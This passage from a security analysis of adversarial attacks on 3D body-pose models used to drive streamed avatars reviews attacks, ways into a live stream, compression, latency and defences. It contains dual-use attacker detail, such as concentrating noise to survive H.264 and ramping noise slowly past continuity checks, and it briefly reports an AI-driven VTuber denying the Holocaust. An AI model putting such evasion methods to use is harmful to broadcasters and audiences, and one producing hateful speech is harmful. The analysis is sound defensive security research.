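LatentStealth's 115% growth rate on SMPLer-X-H is therefore a white-box result. An attacker without the target's weights could compute the noise on a public model and hope it transfers to the target. FGSM's noise is about as faint as LatentStealth's in the second paper's measurements, and in the first paper FGSM lost most of its effect on the smaller models. LatentStealth might transfer better, but the high error it causes in white-box tests isn't evidence of that.

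### The OKS Attack

In *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, Kacper Mroczek and Michal Kepski presented an attack that needs only the joint positions a model returns. They tested it on 2D pose models in video. The attack takes its name from object keypoint similarity, or OKS, a score for how closely two poses match:

OKS = average over the joints of exp( −d² / (2s²κ²) )

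For each joint, d is the distance between its two positions, s is the person's size in the picture, and κ is a constant for that type of joint. Identical poses score 1. If s times κ is 10 pixels for a wrist, a 10-pixel shift lowers the wrist's score to 0.61, and a 20-pixel shift lowers it to 0.14.

The attack first records the model's pose for the clean frame, which serves as the reference, so it doesn't need the true pose. It then adds strong random noise to obtain a starting point where the OKS is low. In each of 15 rounds, it draws 30 random changes to the current noise and rescales them so that the total amount of noise stays the same. It runs the model on all 30 candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score:

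score = 0.9 × OKS with this frame's clean pose + 0.1 × OKS with the previous frame's clean pose

A small extra step then changes the amount of noise, but the paper is unclear about whether the noise increases or decreases. According to the introduction, the step extends the noise, whereas the method section describes a search that starts with strong noise and gradually reduces it.

Mroczek and Kepski give the maximum budget as 2 + 2 × 15 × 30 = 902 queries per frame. Testing each candidate once takes 450 of these, and another 450 presumably cover a second test of each candidate after the amount of noise changes.

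Even 902 queries are far too few to estimate a gradient, so the search can only pick the more harmful of the random patterns it draws. It partly makes up for this by passing most of the finished noise on to the next frame, so in a steady shot the search can continue instead of starting again.

Mroczek and Kepski tested the attack on about a third of the test videos in Penn Action, a collection of sports clips. They also fed the predicted joints to PoseC3D, a separate model that classifies the action in a clip. The random noise in the table had the same limits on queries and noise size as the attack.

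| Pose model | Drop in mean OKS | Action accuracy, clean | Under OKS Attack | Under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 79.0% | 72.9% | 78.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.15 | 73.5% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.08 | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.12 | 71.7% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

The search clearly helps with the first two models. Random noise lowers mean OKS by only 0.04 for ResNet-50 and 0.03 for MobileNetV2, and it lowers action accuracy by about one percentage point for each. For the two YOLO-Pose models, random noise alone causes much of the loss in accuracy (4.3 of the 6.9 points for M and 6.4 of the 13.9 points for S).

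Clips that were already difficult were more vulnerable. With ResNet-50, the videos whose action label changed under attack had a clean OKS of 0.62, compared with 0.76 for the others. A presenter facing a camera in a well-lit studio would presumably be easier for the model than a gymnast or baseball player, and so harder to disrupt.

The noise is probably visible. Its PSNR of 29.3 to 30.5 dB means a typical change of about 8 grey levels, and its SSIM is only 0.68 to 0.71.

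The search doesn't depend on 2D joint positions. An attacker who could read the 179 numbers an EHPS model outputs could replace OKS with the distance between two sets of these numbers. Mroczek and Kepski tested only 2D models, so how well this would work is unknown.

The agents in *PoseExaminer* also needed only a 3D body model's outputs, but they altered the pose of a rendered person. Mroczek and Kepski cite black-box attacks on action recognition that edit the sequence of joints after pose estimation, rather than targeting the pose model. Of the recent pose attacks they list, one also uses OKS but needs the model's gradients, and another is designed to transfer between models.

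### The person detector as a weak point

Like SMPLer-X, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 receive only the part of the frame that a person detector selects. Under the OKS Attack, the average number of lost detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3 with ResNet-50 and from 8.6 to 21.6 with MobileNetV2. Some of the damage therefore happened before the pose model received an image.

Mroczek and Kepski separated the two stages by giving the pose models boxes that the noise couldn't affect. In one test they used the boxes the detector had drawn on the clean frames, and in another they used the boxes that come with the dataset. The table shows the drop in mean OKS.

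| Source of the box | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on the attacked frame | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| Detector on the clean frame | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| Dataset's own box | 0.041 | 0.071 |

Using the box from the clean frame removes 59% of the drop for ResNet-50 and 43% for MobileNetV2. These percentages may be specific to this search, which scored the whole system's output and so favored noise that disrupted either stage. A search directed at the pose model alone might have damaged it more. The attack also lowered the OKS of YOLO-Pose, which finds people and their joints in a single pass without a separate detector.

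The EHPS results in the TBA and LatentStealth papers may not include errors from the person detector, because UBody comes with a box for each person and researchers commonly use such boxes when they score pose models. A live system has to draw its own boxes on the altered frames, so the total damage could be larger than the papers report.

Even if a company keeps its pose model secret, it may use a public detector whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could then compute noise against the detector with white-box access. Shah and colleagues crippled a 2D system this way without attacking its pose model. If the detector misses the presenter, the avatar receives no new pose and might simply freeze. A detection box that cuts off an arm could be worse, because the pose model would still return a complete body, including a guess at the arm's position.

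## Could such an attack reach a live stream?

An attacker could probably get harmful noise into a live stream, but usually only after taking control of the camera feed or the computer that processes it. With that much control, they could replace the picture instead. Neither TBA nor LatentStealth was tested on a running stream, and ordinary video compression would probably erase noise as faint as LatentStealth's. Wrong pose estimates wouldn't cause the most lurid harms in the papers, a severed head and falling clothes.

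### Entry points

The noise has to be in the image before the EHPS model reads it, which leaves five places to add it.

| Entry point | Control the attacker needs | Simpler sabotage with the same control |
|---|---|---|
| The scene (clothing, printed patterns, light) | Access to the studio or to what the presenter wears | Walk into the shot or switch off the lights |
| The camera or its driver | Malicious software on the presenter's computer, or equipment that interferes with the sensor | Freeze or replace the picture |
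| Software that enhances the video | A tampered program that the operator installs | Output a blank picture |
| The network link to a cloud service | A position on the link and the ability to read and rewrite the video | Cut the connection or send other video |
| Video uploaded for later animation | The file, before or after the upload | Replace the file |

The scene is the only entry point where an outsider might need no access, since a viewer could mail the presenter a patterned shirt. The pattern would have to work in every pose and under the studio's lighting. TBA and LatentStealth can't produce such a pattern because they compute noise for an existing photo.

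*RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways to attack the camera or the network, drawn from earlier security research. Malware can arrive with a software update, an intruder can intercept unencrypted camera links (which the paper says are common in video surveillance), and an injected signal can disturb the sensor. The paper's experiments start from video that already contains the adversarial noise, so they don't test how hard any of these attacks would be in an avatar studio. On an encrypted link, an intruder could block the video but not alter its pixels.

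An intruder on the presenter's computer could feed the EHPS model a video of someone making an obscene gesture. The model would reproduce the gesture accurately for as long as the intruder liked. No published noise attack on these models can do this. The intruder could also change the 179 numbers after the model produces them. The advantage of noise is that the camera picture still looks normal to an operator monitoring it, and the result resembles an ordinary tracking fault.

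With a tampered image enhancer, an attacker would not need to compute noise during the show. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) describes networks that enlarge and sharpen images but also mislead a classifier applied to their output. The tests cover one type of classifier and one pair of classes, and no pose models.

An attacker has unlimited time to alter a video before uploading it, but people who upload their own footage would only spoil their own avatars. A more worrying case is an altered dance clip that strangers download and use to animate their characters. They would normally see the result before publishing it, so this is less of a threat to a live show.

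### Cropping and resizing

Li, Geng and colleagues assume the attacker submits the altered image directly to the model. In a live system, noise added at the camera has to survive cropping and resizing before it reaches the model.

Suppose the presenter's box measures 1,024 by 768 camera pixels. Shrinking it to SMPLer-X's input size of 512 by 384 pixels averages each block of four pixels into one. If the changes to the four pixels are independent, averaging halves the typical change. An attacker can avoid this loss by changing all four pixels equally, but has to know exactly where the box lies. The detector computes a new box for every frame, and a shift of one pixel would mix neighbouring blocks.

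### Video compression

Compression can affect the attack only if it comes before pose estimation. When the EHPS model runs on the presenter's computer, the broadcast encoder compresses the finished avatar and doesn't alter the noise in the camera video. When the computer sends the camera video to a cloud service for pose estimation, the encoder compresses the video, including the noise, before the model processes it.

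H.264, a widely used video standard, predicts each small block of the picture from its surroundings or from other frames. It converts the remaining difference into frequencies and rounds the strength of each one to a multiple of a step size:

stored strength = step × round( strength / step ), with step ≈ 2^((QP − 4)/6)

The quantisation parameter (QP) runs from 0 to 51. At QP 23 the rounding step is about 9, so a strength of 3 becomes 0 and a strength of 13 becomes 9. The conversion to frequencies preserves the overall size of the noise, so if LatentStealth's noise is spread evenly over the frequencies, its typical change of 1.1 grey levels gives a typical strength of 1.1. Almost all of it would round to zero on a plain background. Some might survive in textured areas, where a small change can push a value to the next step. TBA's noise, at 52 grey levels, would survive easily, but an operator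 could see it.

Li, Geng and colleagues concede that compression might nullify their noise. Chang and colleagues measured how compression affects attacks on networks that recognise actions in video. Two earlier attacks fooled these networks on 32% to 60% of clips with the mildest compression, but on only 6% to 11% with the strongest.

Chang and colleagues then accounted for compression when calculating their own noise, which changes a colour value by at most 10 levels. The attack succeeded on 81% to 83% of clips under mild compression and 70% to 74% under strong compression. An attacker who plans for the codec can therefore succeed despite compression, at least against a classifier. These tests used a codec built from neural networks, and Chang and colleagues don't report how well the attack on classifiers survives H.264.

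### Taking over the encoder

Both EHPS attack papers cite *On the Robustness of Neural-Enhanced Video Streaming against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that systems like those they study are vulnerable. The attack in that paper did disrupt pose estimation, but it requires control of the video encoder.

Zhou and colleagues studied a service that saves bandwidth by sending small frames. The sender might shrink the video from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 480 by 270 and compress it. The server decompresses the video, enlarges it with a super-resolution network and passes it to other networks, such as a pose estimator. Ordinary adversarial noise had little effect on the enlarged video because the encoder removed most of the noise.

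Their attack, codec hijacking, adds faint noise to the small frames and sets the QP separately for each block so that the encoder preserves the noise. Either change alone does little damage, but together they fill the enlarged video with blur and moiré, the rippling pattern that fine stripes produce on camera. The attack also keeps the file within its normal size, so checking the data rate would reveal nothing unusual.

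On Human3.6M, a large collection of pose recordings, the share of correctly placed joints fell from 87–98%, depending on the joint, to 32–38%. For this test Zhou and colleagues used ESRGAN, whose output the attack degraded most among the ten super-resolution networks they compared. Under attack, its output had a PSNR of 14 dB, about the same as a photo altered by TBA, while the other networks' output had 19 to 21 dB. The pose estimator was given a badly damaged picture, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of faint noise.

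An avatar service would rarely need this kind of enlargement, because SMPLer-X shrinks most camera images anyway. Enlarging the video first would help only if the upload were very small.

### 33 milliseconds per frame

At 30 frames a second, a frame arrives every 33 ms. Neither EHPS attack paper gives a running time, but Cai and colleagues' speed measurements allow a rough estimate. Each attack step needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which usually takes about twice as long. One more forward pass produces the clean output for comparison.

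| Attack | Work, in forward passes | Time on SMPLer-X-S | Time on SMPLer-X-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 4 | 110 ms | 229 ms |
| LatentStealth, 3 steps | 10 | 276 ms | 571 ms |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61 | 1.7 s | 3.5 s |

These times are for a V100 card and exclude the time taken by LatentStealth's VAE. A card four times as fast would bring FGSM within the limit for the smallest model. About 18 V100 cards, with the frames divided among them, could keep up with LatentStealth on the largest model, but each frame would arrive more than half a second late. The audience of a one-way broadcast might not notice the delay unless the avatar lagged behind the sound.

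TBA would be much slower because it trains two networks before PGD starts. The OKS Attack could use its full 902 queries only if each took less than 0.04 ms.

Zhou and colleagues report a much faster attack, which takes under 300 ms for ten seconds of video, and say that encoding is 30 to 40 times slower. These times are hard to reconcile with their algorithm, which tries new QP values block by block. A frame of 480 by 270 pixels has about 510 blocks, and each trial needs the size of the compressed video and the quality of the result, which normally means running the encoder. The reported time probably leaves out those runs.

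An attacker could avoid the time limit by preparing the noise in advance. Chang and colleagues computed patterns that work on any video and can start at any frame. Against classifiers whose weights the attacker knew, the patterns reached success rates of up to 85% on one dataset and 88% on another. Shah and colleagues' fixed patterns were also effective against 2D pose models. Adding a pattern to a frame takes one addition per colour value, which any computer can do in time. Nobody seems to have tested a fixed pattern on an EHPS model, so it is unclear how much the 33 ms limit would hinder an attacker.

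### Keeping the avatar in the wrong pose

TBA and LatentStealth were scored frame by frame, and the average error doesn't show whether the avatar would tremble or settle into a wrong pose. Smoothing affects the two cases very differently. If the error points in a random direction in each frame, the filter from the earlier example reduces it to

remaining error = error per frame × √( a / (2 − a) )

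With a = 0.3, smoothing reduces random errors of 50 mm per frame to a jitter of about 21 mm. If the error points in the same direction in every frame, smoothing only delays it.

Both attacks start from new random noise for each image, and neither loss specifies a direction for the error, so the errors might partly cancel across frames. But consecutive frames of a seated presenter are nearly identical, so the model may well fail in the same way on each one. Both teams could have checked this on the continuous sequences in 3DPW.

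### Severed heads, lost clothing and offensive gestures

Li and colleagues warn of broadcast incidents, damage to reputations and, in virtual reality, "virtual terrorism". Li, Geng and colleagues also warn of violent actions and racially offensive gestures. They write that an attack could make an avatar's head look severed or its clothing fall off, leading to incidents "involving horror or pornography".

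SMPL-X can't come apart in this way. A fixed set of triangles joins its vertices, and the pose numbers can move the vertices but not cut the triangles. The worst they can do to the neck is pinch it. If a ring of skin follows the head and the trunk equally, and the head twists by an angle θ, linear blend skinning gives

neck width = normal width × cos(θ/2)

Twisting the head by 60 degrees leaves the neck with 87% of its width, and the neck would narrow to a point only at 180 degrees. Under LatentStealth, SMPLer-X-H's average face error on UBody is 28 mm. Even if all of that error came from twisting the head, and the face were 150 mm from the axis, the twist would be about 11 degrees and the neck would lose less than 1% of its width. Single frames could have much larger errors than the average, but the head would stay connected to the body.

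SMPL-X doesn't model clothes either, so none of the 179 numbers can remove them. If the on-screen character's head or clothes are separate objects, an extreme pose might open a gap at the collar or push skin through the fabric. That would depend on how the artist built the character, and limits on joint angles could prevent much of it.

Offensive gestures are more plausible, because they need only joint rotations. But neither EHPS attack targets a particular pose. To produce a chosen gesture, the attacker would have to minimise the distance to a target pose instead. Shah and colleagues' targeted attacks on 2D models succeeded but took 100 steps.

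The movements would also have to be much larger. If a presenter's wrist is 550 mm from the shoulder, raising the straight arm 120 degrees from their side moves the wrist about 950 mm, while LatentStealth adds 47 mm to the average error over the whole body. An obscene finger gesture seems even less likely, since the attack hardly changes the shape of the hand. The attack is more likely to make the presenter slump, twist or point the wrong way, which could still interrupt a show.

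The "virtual terrorism" claim does not include a scenario. Distorting someone's avatar could humiliate that person or mislead the people around them, but changing pose numbers doesn't give the attacker control of the person's account or the virtual world.

### Reported failures

Some digital humans have no performer, so an attacker has no camera feed to alter. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (2025) studies Neuro-sama, the most popular AI-driven VTuber (a streamer who appears as an animated character), with 845,000 followers on Twitch. An AI program controls the character, and viewers can prompt it through the chat.

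Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023) reports that Neuro-sama denied the Holocaust on stream. The failure was in what the program said and did not involve pose estimation. A viewer who wants to cause trouble for a host of this kind can simply type in the chat, without access to a camera or a model.

No publicly reported failure of a digital-human stream in 2025 or 2026 seems to have involved an attack on pose estimation. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks took place, because a twisted arm on an avatar looks like an ordinary tracking error, and an operator would have little reason to investigate or report it.

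## Which defences exist, and which have been tested on body-pose models?

No published study seems to have tested a defence on an EHPS model. Researchers have trained 2D pose models to cope with blur, sensor noise and bad weather. One team has also trained a 3D model, which copies poses from one mesh to another, to resist a simple attack. Anything further about defending EHPS models has to be estimated from related work.

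Neither attack paper fills the gap. Li and colleagues leave "adaptive defense mechanisms and certifiably robust EHPS models" to future work. In the revised LatentStealth paper, Li, Geng and colleagues concede that they measured only the attack's effect, and that it may be unrealistic to assume a service passes images to its model unaltered. They list compression, smoothing filters and feature denoising, none of which they tested, as steps that secure systems often include and that might weaken or cancel their noise.

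| Defence | Closest published test | What the model faced |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image | none known for EHPS | – |
| Training on corrupted images | 2D body joints, 2D hand joints | natural corruption |
| Adversarial training | 3D pose transfer between meshes | a one-step attack |
| Verification | keypoints on a photographed aircraft | mixtures of a photo and altered copies |
| Randomised smoothing | none known for EHPS | – |
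| Checking the output | none known for EHPS | – |

### Cleaning the image

The defence that needs the least computation alters every frame slightly to try to destroy the noise. Blurring replaces each colour value with an average of its neighbours. If the changes at neighbouring pixels are independent, averaging over 3 by 3 pixels cuts their typical size to a third, from 1.1 grey levels to about 0.4 for LatentStealth and from 52 to 17 for TBA. JPEG compression, like H.264, converts small blocks of the picture into frequencies and rounds their strengths, which removes faint noise from plain surfaces.

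Both methods also remove detail that the model needs. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this reduces accuracy, because its 15 corruptions include blur and JPEG compression. HRNet-W48, a strong 2D network, had an average precision of 76.3 on clean COCO photos, 57.1 after JPEG compression and 47.6 with out-of-focus blur. The last two figures are averages over five strengths, so a light setting would reduce precision less. SMPLer-X may also lose less accuracy, given its much larger training set.

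Purification rebuilds the picture with a generative model. A diffusion model adds random noise to mask the adversarial pattern, then removes the noise over many steps. Each step needs a pass through a large network, so the full process would be hard to fit into the 40 milliseconds between frames. A VAE needs only one pass through its encoder and decoder.

The LatentStealth ablation can be used to estimate how much error VAE cleaning would add to harmless frames. One version adds noise to the latent code without refinement, which changes a photo in nearly the same way as cleaning would. By this estimate, a service that runs SMPLer-X-H and cleans every frame would add about 6.46 mm of error to every ordinary show, more than a third of what TBA adds during an attack.

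### Attackers who know about the defence

Running existing adversarial images through a filter shows only whether the filter stops attackers who don't know about it. Someone who does know would compute the noise for the whole chain, filter included:

loss = distance( model( filter( x + δ ) ), reference )

At the rounding step of 9 used in the earlier example, H.264 removes evenly spread noise as faint as LatentStealth's from a plain background, but it rounds a frequency strength of 4.6 up to 9. An attacker can put the same total amount of noise into about one frequency in 18, at a strength of 4.6 each, and all of it will survive at almost twice its original strength.

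Rounding makes the attacker's gradient harder to compute because the slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Attackers commonly get around this by applying the rounding in the forward pass and treating it as if it changed nothing in the backward pass. If the defence blurs each frame by a random amount, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

Chang and colleagues' work on video classifiers shows why defences need to be tested against attacks that take them into account. Strong compression would have looked like an excellent defence if only the older attacks had been tried, but the attack that took compression into account still succeeded on most clips.

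An attacker facing VAE cleaning would have to backpropagate through both the VAE and the pose model. Li, Geng and colleagues did much the same when they refined noise in the VAE's latent code, and they ran out of memory with SMPLer-X-H on a 45 GB system. A rented data-centre card with 80 GB would probably be enough, so this defence would make the attack more expensive without preventing it.

Even an undefended model can look safe if its gradient is broken. In the LatentStealth paper, FGSM and PGD barely changed Hand4Whole's error, but TBA and LatentStealth both raised it. If someone had added a defence to Hand4Whole and tested it only with FGSM and PGD, the defence would have seemed to work.

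### Training on corrupted images

Two methods from 2021 train pose models to tolerate natural corruption, which, unlike an attack, is not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

AdvMix, the training method by Wang and colleagues, trains two networks against each other. The software makes two altered copies of each photo, for example by masking out parts of it. A generator network then sets, pixel by pixel, how to mix the copies with the original. The generator trains to raise the pose model's error, while the pose model trains to lower it. A frozen copy of the pose model, already trained on clean photos, supplies a second training target to preserve accuracy on clean images.

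AdvMix raised the average precision of one 2D method on corrupted images from 39.9 to 45.4 and kept accuracy on clean images about the same or slightly better. It adds no computation during a broadcast, because only training uses the generator and the frozen copy. Despite its name, AdvMix is weak evidence about adversarial noise, because its generator can only blend ready-made copies of an image, whereas an attacker can choose every colour value separately.

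In *Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) worked on 2D hand keypoints. They noticed that a heatmap often has two nearly equal peaks, so a tiny change in the image can make the keypoint jump from one to the other. They added a layer that multiplies the heatmap by itself, trained the network on a sharper target, and penalised differences between its outputs for a clean image and a corrupted copy. They trained on ten corruptions and tested on five others.

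The table gives their scores on RHD, a set of computer-generated hands. The score summarises the share of keypoints within 0 to 30 pixels of the true position, and higher is better.

| Test images | Ordinary heatmap training | Stable heatmap regression |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.23 | 80.30 |
| Colour saturation | 73.37 | 72.94 |
| JPEG compression | 66.29 | 67.82 |
| Spatter | 69.69 | 73.41 |
| Gaussian blur | 51.48 | 64.80 |
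| Speckle noise | 41.95 | 66.99 |

The biggest gains came on speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which resemble the Gaussian noise and out-of-focus blur used in training. On STB, a set of real hand images, the Gaussian blur score barely rose (from 59.58 to 59.79), but the speckle score rose from 29.03 to 45.21.

Zhang and colleagues tested no deliberate attack, and their self-multiplying layer may offer one an opening. By their own formulas, a bell-shaped peak of spread σ at row r and column c leaves the layer with a height proportional to

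(original height)² × exp( −(r − c)² / 4σ² )

The layer therefore favours peaks on the heatmap's diagonal, where the row and column numbers match. Suppose σ is 2, the real peak is at row 40 and column 30, and a false peak a tenth as high lies on the diagonal. The false peak comes out about five times as strong as the real one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the diagonal isn't always right, and training may teach the network to avoid such heatmaps. But an attacker who had read the paper would know to put a false peak on the diagonal.

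Most of this design wouldn't carry over to EHPS models, because they don't produce their final rotations from heatmaps. The penalty on changes between clean and corrupted copies would still apply, since it works with any output.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. For each example, the software first looks for the most harmful noise within a limit, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the altered image:

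minimise over weights: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error( model(x + δ), true pose ) ]

One of Zhang and colleagues' comparison models used adversarial training. It lost about one point on clean images, scoring 81.2 instead of 82.2 on RHD and 79.3 instead of 80.4 on STB. The comparison used only natural corruptions, so it doesn't show whether the model resisted attacks.

*Towards Robust 3D Pose Transfer with Adversarial Learning* provides the closest evidence on defending EHPS models. Its model, 3D-PoseMAE, takes a body mesh or a cloud of 3D points and transfers its pose to another character. The attack shifts the input points in one step along the gradient, and the model trains on the shifted points. Training uses only clean examples for the first 200 of its 400 passes through the data, because a barely trained model learns little from attacks. A filter also removes stray points,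 so the model doesn't train on examples that simple cleaning would catch.

The team trained three older models in the same way. The table shows each model's error under attack, as a mean squared distance in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-PoseMAE | 77.6 | 16.9 | 78% |
| GC-Transformer | 105.2 | 19.3 | 82% |
| NPT | 237.6 | 59.0 | 75% |
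| NPT-MP | 307.1 | 62.3 | 80% |

These are squared distances, so the typical distance falls by only about half. The attack also still works, since the adversarially trained 3D-PoseMAE's typical distance under attack is about five times that of the ordinarily trained version on clean input, where the error is 0.6.

These results come from the same one-step attack used in training. On 2D pose models, Shah and colleagues found that ten small steps did far more damage than one large step, so a stronger attack might undo much of the gain. The main results also omit the clean error of the adversarially trained models, so they don't show how much accuracy the training sacrifices on unattacked images.

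Adversarial training took 40 hours on four V100 cards, compared with 15 hours for clean training. Since only the second half used attacks, each adversarial pass probably took more than four times as long as a clean one. The team also considered the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it would have made training more than 900 times longer, or about a year and a half. An EHPS version would have to attack camera images instead of meshes, and SMPLer-X has 4.5 million training examples.

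### Guarantees

A model that does well in such tests may still fail against a stronger attack. Verification tries to prove that no attack within a stated set can succeed. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) describes verification of keypoint detectors as largely unexplored. It proposes a method for networks that output heatmaps, illustrated with keypoints on a parked aircraft.

The method starts with a photo and several altered copies, and considers every possible blend of them. It computes a set of heatmaps that includes everything the network could output for any blend. A solver then searches this set for heatmaps whose highest points lie outside the permitted error. If it finds none, the network is provably safe for all the blends. If it finds any, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps the network would never produce.

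Earlier methods checked each keypoint separately. If two keypoints may be off by six pixels in total, a separate check has to limit each to three, so it rejects errors of four and one pixels even though their total is acceptable. Luo and Liu check all the keypoints jointly, and they report that their method still works at strict error limits where separate checks fail. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) derives such limits for each keypoint from a required pose accuracy, by working out how keypoint errors affect the final pose.

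Neither method covers the noise in the EHPS attacks. A blend of a few pictures can represent a shadow or a small obstruction of varying strength, but adversarial noise can change each of the 589,824 colour values in a SMPLer-X crop separately, and representing that as a blend would take 2 to the power of 589,824 pictures. For an EHPS model, a verifier could skip the search for the highest points and bound the 179 output numbers directly. It would still have to calculate the noise's effect through a transformer with at least 32 million parameters, and its bounds would probably become too loose to be useful.

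Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the model as a closed box. The service adds fresh random noise to many copies of the frame, runs the model on each and takes the median of every output number. If the random noise has a spread of σ per colour value and the attacker's noise has a total size of ε (the square root of the sum of all squared changes), the median on the attacked frame must lie between two percentiles of the noisy outputs for the clean frame:

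lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε equals σ, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which may be a narrow range if the model's output varies little under noise.

This guarantee is hard to use on large images because small changes to many colour values add up. With colour values from 0 to 1, Li, Geng and colleagues measured a total size of 3.37 for LatentStealth's noise, even though each value barely changes. To set σ to 3.37, the service would have to add random noise of about 860 grey levels, which would obliterate the picture. With a more tolerable σ of 0.1, or 25 grey levels, ε is almost 34 times σ, and the guarantee gives no useful bound. At that setting, the range from the 16th to the 84th percentile covers only attacks that typically change each value by about 0.03 grey levels.

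Smoothing is also slow. At 25 frames per second, processing 100 copies of each frame requires 2,500 model runs per second. SMPLer-X-S runs about 36 times per second on a V100 GPU when it processes one image at a time, so keeping up with the video would take about 70 GPUs, or fewer with batching.

### Checking the estimated pose

A service can also look for signs that the estimated pose is wrong, without changing the image. A continuity check compares each estimate with the previous one and raises an alarm if the body has moved too far. The threshold might be an average movement of 30 mm across the mesh points, measured after the pelvises are aligned.

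The published errors can be used to calculate the minimum distance an estimate jumps when an attack starts. If an estimate is 41.22 mm from the reference before the attack and 88.60 mm from it once the attack starts, it must have moved at least 47.38 mm. The table applies this calculation to SMPLer-X-H's average errors on UBody, for a presenter who is sitting still.

| Event | Average movement per frame | Alarm at 30 mm? |
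|---|---|---|
| LatentStealth starts in a single frame | at least 47 mm | yes |
| TBA starts in a single frame | at least 17 mm | uncertain |
| LatentStealth error builds up over 24 frames | about 2 mm | no |

An attacker who knows about the check can therefore increase the noise gradually, so that the avatar reaches the same wrong pose in about a second without moving fast enough to trigger the check. Lowering the threshold to 2 mm would catch this drift, but it would also trigger a false alarm whenever the presenter moved.

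The same limitation applies to a single joint. A presenter's hand can easily move at 2 metres per second, or 80 mm per frame, so a continuity check has to allow that speed. In the earlier example of a straight arm raised by 120 degrees, the wrist travels about 1,150 mm along an arc. A false version of this gesture would take 15 frames, or 0.6 seconds, at the permitted speed. The check can therefore catch movements too fast for a person, but not a false gesture at normal speed.

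The service also has to decide what to do after an alarm. If it holds the last accepted pose until new estimates are close to that pose again, a persistent attack freezes the avatar, and a false alarm after a quick movement might freeze it too. Taking the median of five successive frames avoids the freeze and removes up to two bad frames. However, the filter fails if three of the five frames are bad and agree with each other, and it delays the avatar by two frames.

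Joint limits reject poses that a body can't adopt, such as an elbow bent backwards. They would catch some of the impossible bodies that Li and colleagues report under TBA. But most of the error that TBA adds on UBody disappears when Procrustes analysis rotates and rescales the whole figure, and joint limits don't restrict which way a person faces. A studio could add its own limit on how far a seated presenter may lean or turn. LatentStealth distorts posture more than TBA does, so joint limits might catch it more often.

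Another check is to run two models and compare their estimates. On clean UBody images, SMPLer-X-H has an error of 41.22 mm and OSX 86.37 mm, so their estimates must differ by at least 45 mm on average even without an attack. A 17 mm shift from TBA could easily go unnoticed in that disagreement. SMPLer-X-L is closer to H in accuracy, but noise made for H raises L's error by almost as much (15.03 mm), and the two models might go wrong in the same direction.

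Adding a second camera at a different angle would make the system harder to fool, because the attacker would need to alter both pictures to show the same false pose in 3D. The studio would have to calibrate the cameras and run the model twice per frame. A second camera wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the computer that receives both feeds.

### Designing a proper test

A convincing experiment could use SMPLer-X-S, which is fast enough for live use, and SMPLer-X-H, the most accurate version. It would run the whole pipeline, including a detector that draws its own boxes on the altered frames, on continuous video from 3DPW and UBody. The defence might combine light compression, adversarial fine-tuning and a continuity check, and the experiment would test these separately and together.

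The team should first measure how much pose error (in millimetres) and delay (in milliseconds) the defence adds when there is no attack, and how often it raises false alarms. An hour of video at 25 frames per second has 90,000 frames, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt the show 90 times.

Each attack condition would then answer a different question.

| Noise | What it would show |
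|---|---|
| Random, same size as the attack | how much damage any noise of that strength does |
| FGSM, PGD, TBA and LatentStealth, made for the undefended model | protection against attackers who don't know about the defence |
| PGD through the whole defended pipeline, with many steps and restarts | protection against attackers who know about it |
| Made for another defended model | protection when the attacker lacks the weights |
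| A slow fade-in over several seconds | whether the continuity check misses drift |

All the attacks need to be tested at the same noise limits, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, but existing comparisons don't do this. The revised LatentStealth paper gives PSNR scores of 26.91 dB for FGSM and 24.90 dB for PGD, down from 46.69 and 40.79 dB in an earlier version. The new scores correspond to typical changes of about 12 and 14 grey levels, compared with 1.1 for LatentStealth. The revision also gives settings needed for replication, including a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, on the change to any colour value. The reference for the attack is the model's output on the clean image, which an attacker could obtain during a show.

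Some simple checks would reveal a faulty attack. The damage should grow with the noise limit and the number of steps, and an attacker with the model's weights should do at least as well as one without them. Every defence should fail when the noise is unlimited, and if one doesn't, the attack is probably broken.

The error growth rate would be a poor way to score the result. Suppose heavy blurring raises the clean error from 41 to 60 mm, and an attack then raises it to 66 mm. The growth rate is only 10%, compared with 41% for TBA on the undefended model. But the blurred system has a larger error without an attack (60 mm) than the undefended one has under TBA (58 mm). The team should report errors in millimetres, how far the attack moves each estimate from its clean version, and how long the avatar stays in a wrong pose, because averages alone would hide a few seconds of failure that viewers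 would remember.

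## Why has security work lagged behind accuracy work?

EHPS researchers compete on accuracy because public benchmarks measure it, and the main benchmarks contain no attacks. The cost of adversarial training is a smaller reason, since a team could probably make an existing model more robust for less than it cost to train. For avatars, neglecting security may even be reasonable, because an attacker who can add adversarial noise to the input usually has easier ways to disrupt a show.

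### Half the error on UBody

The table shows progress on UBody, the dataset closest to a live stream. The errors come from accuracy papers and differ somewhat from the clean errors in the attack papers. Speeds are for a V100 card.

| Model | Training data | Includes UBody? | Parameters | Whole-body MPVPE (mm) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
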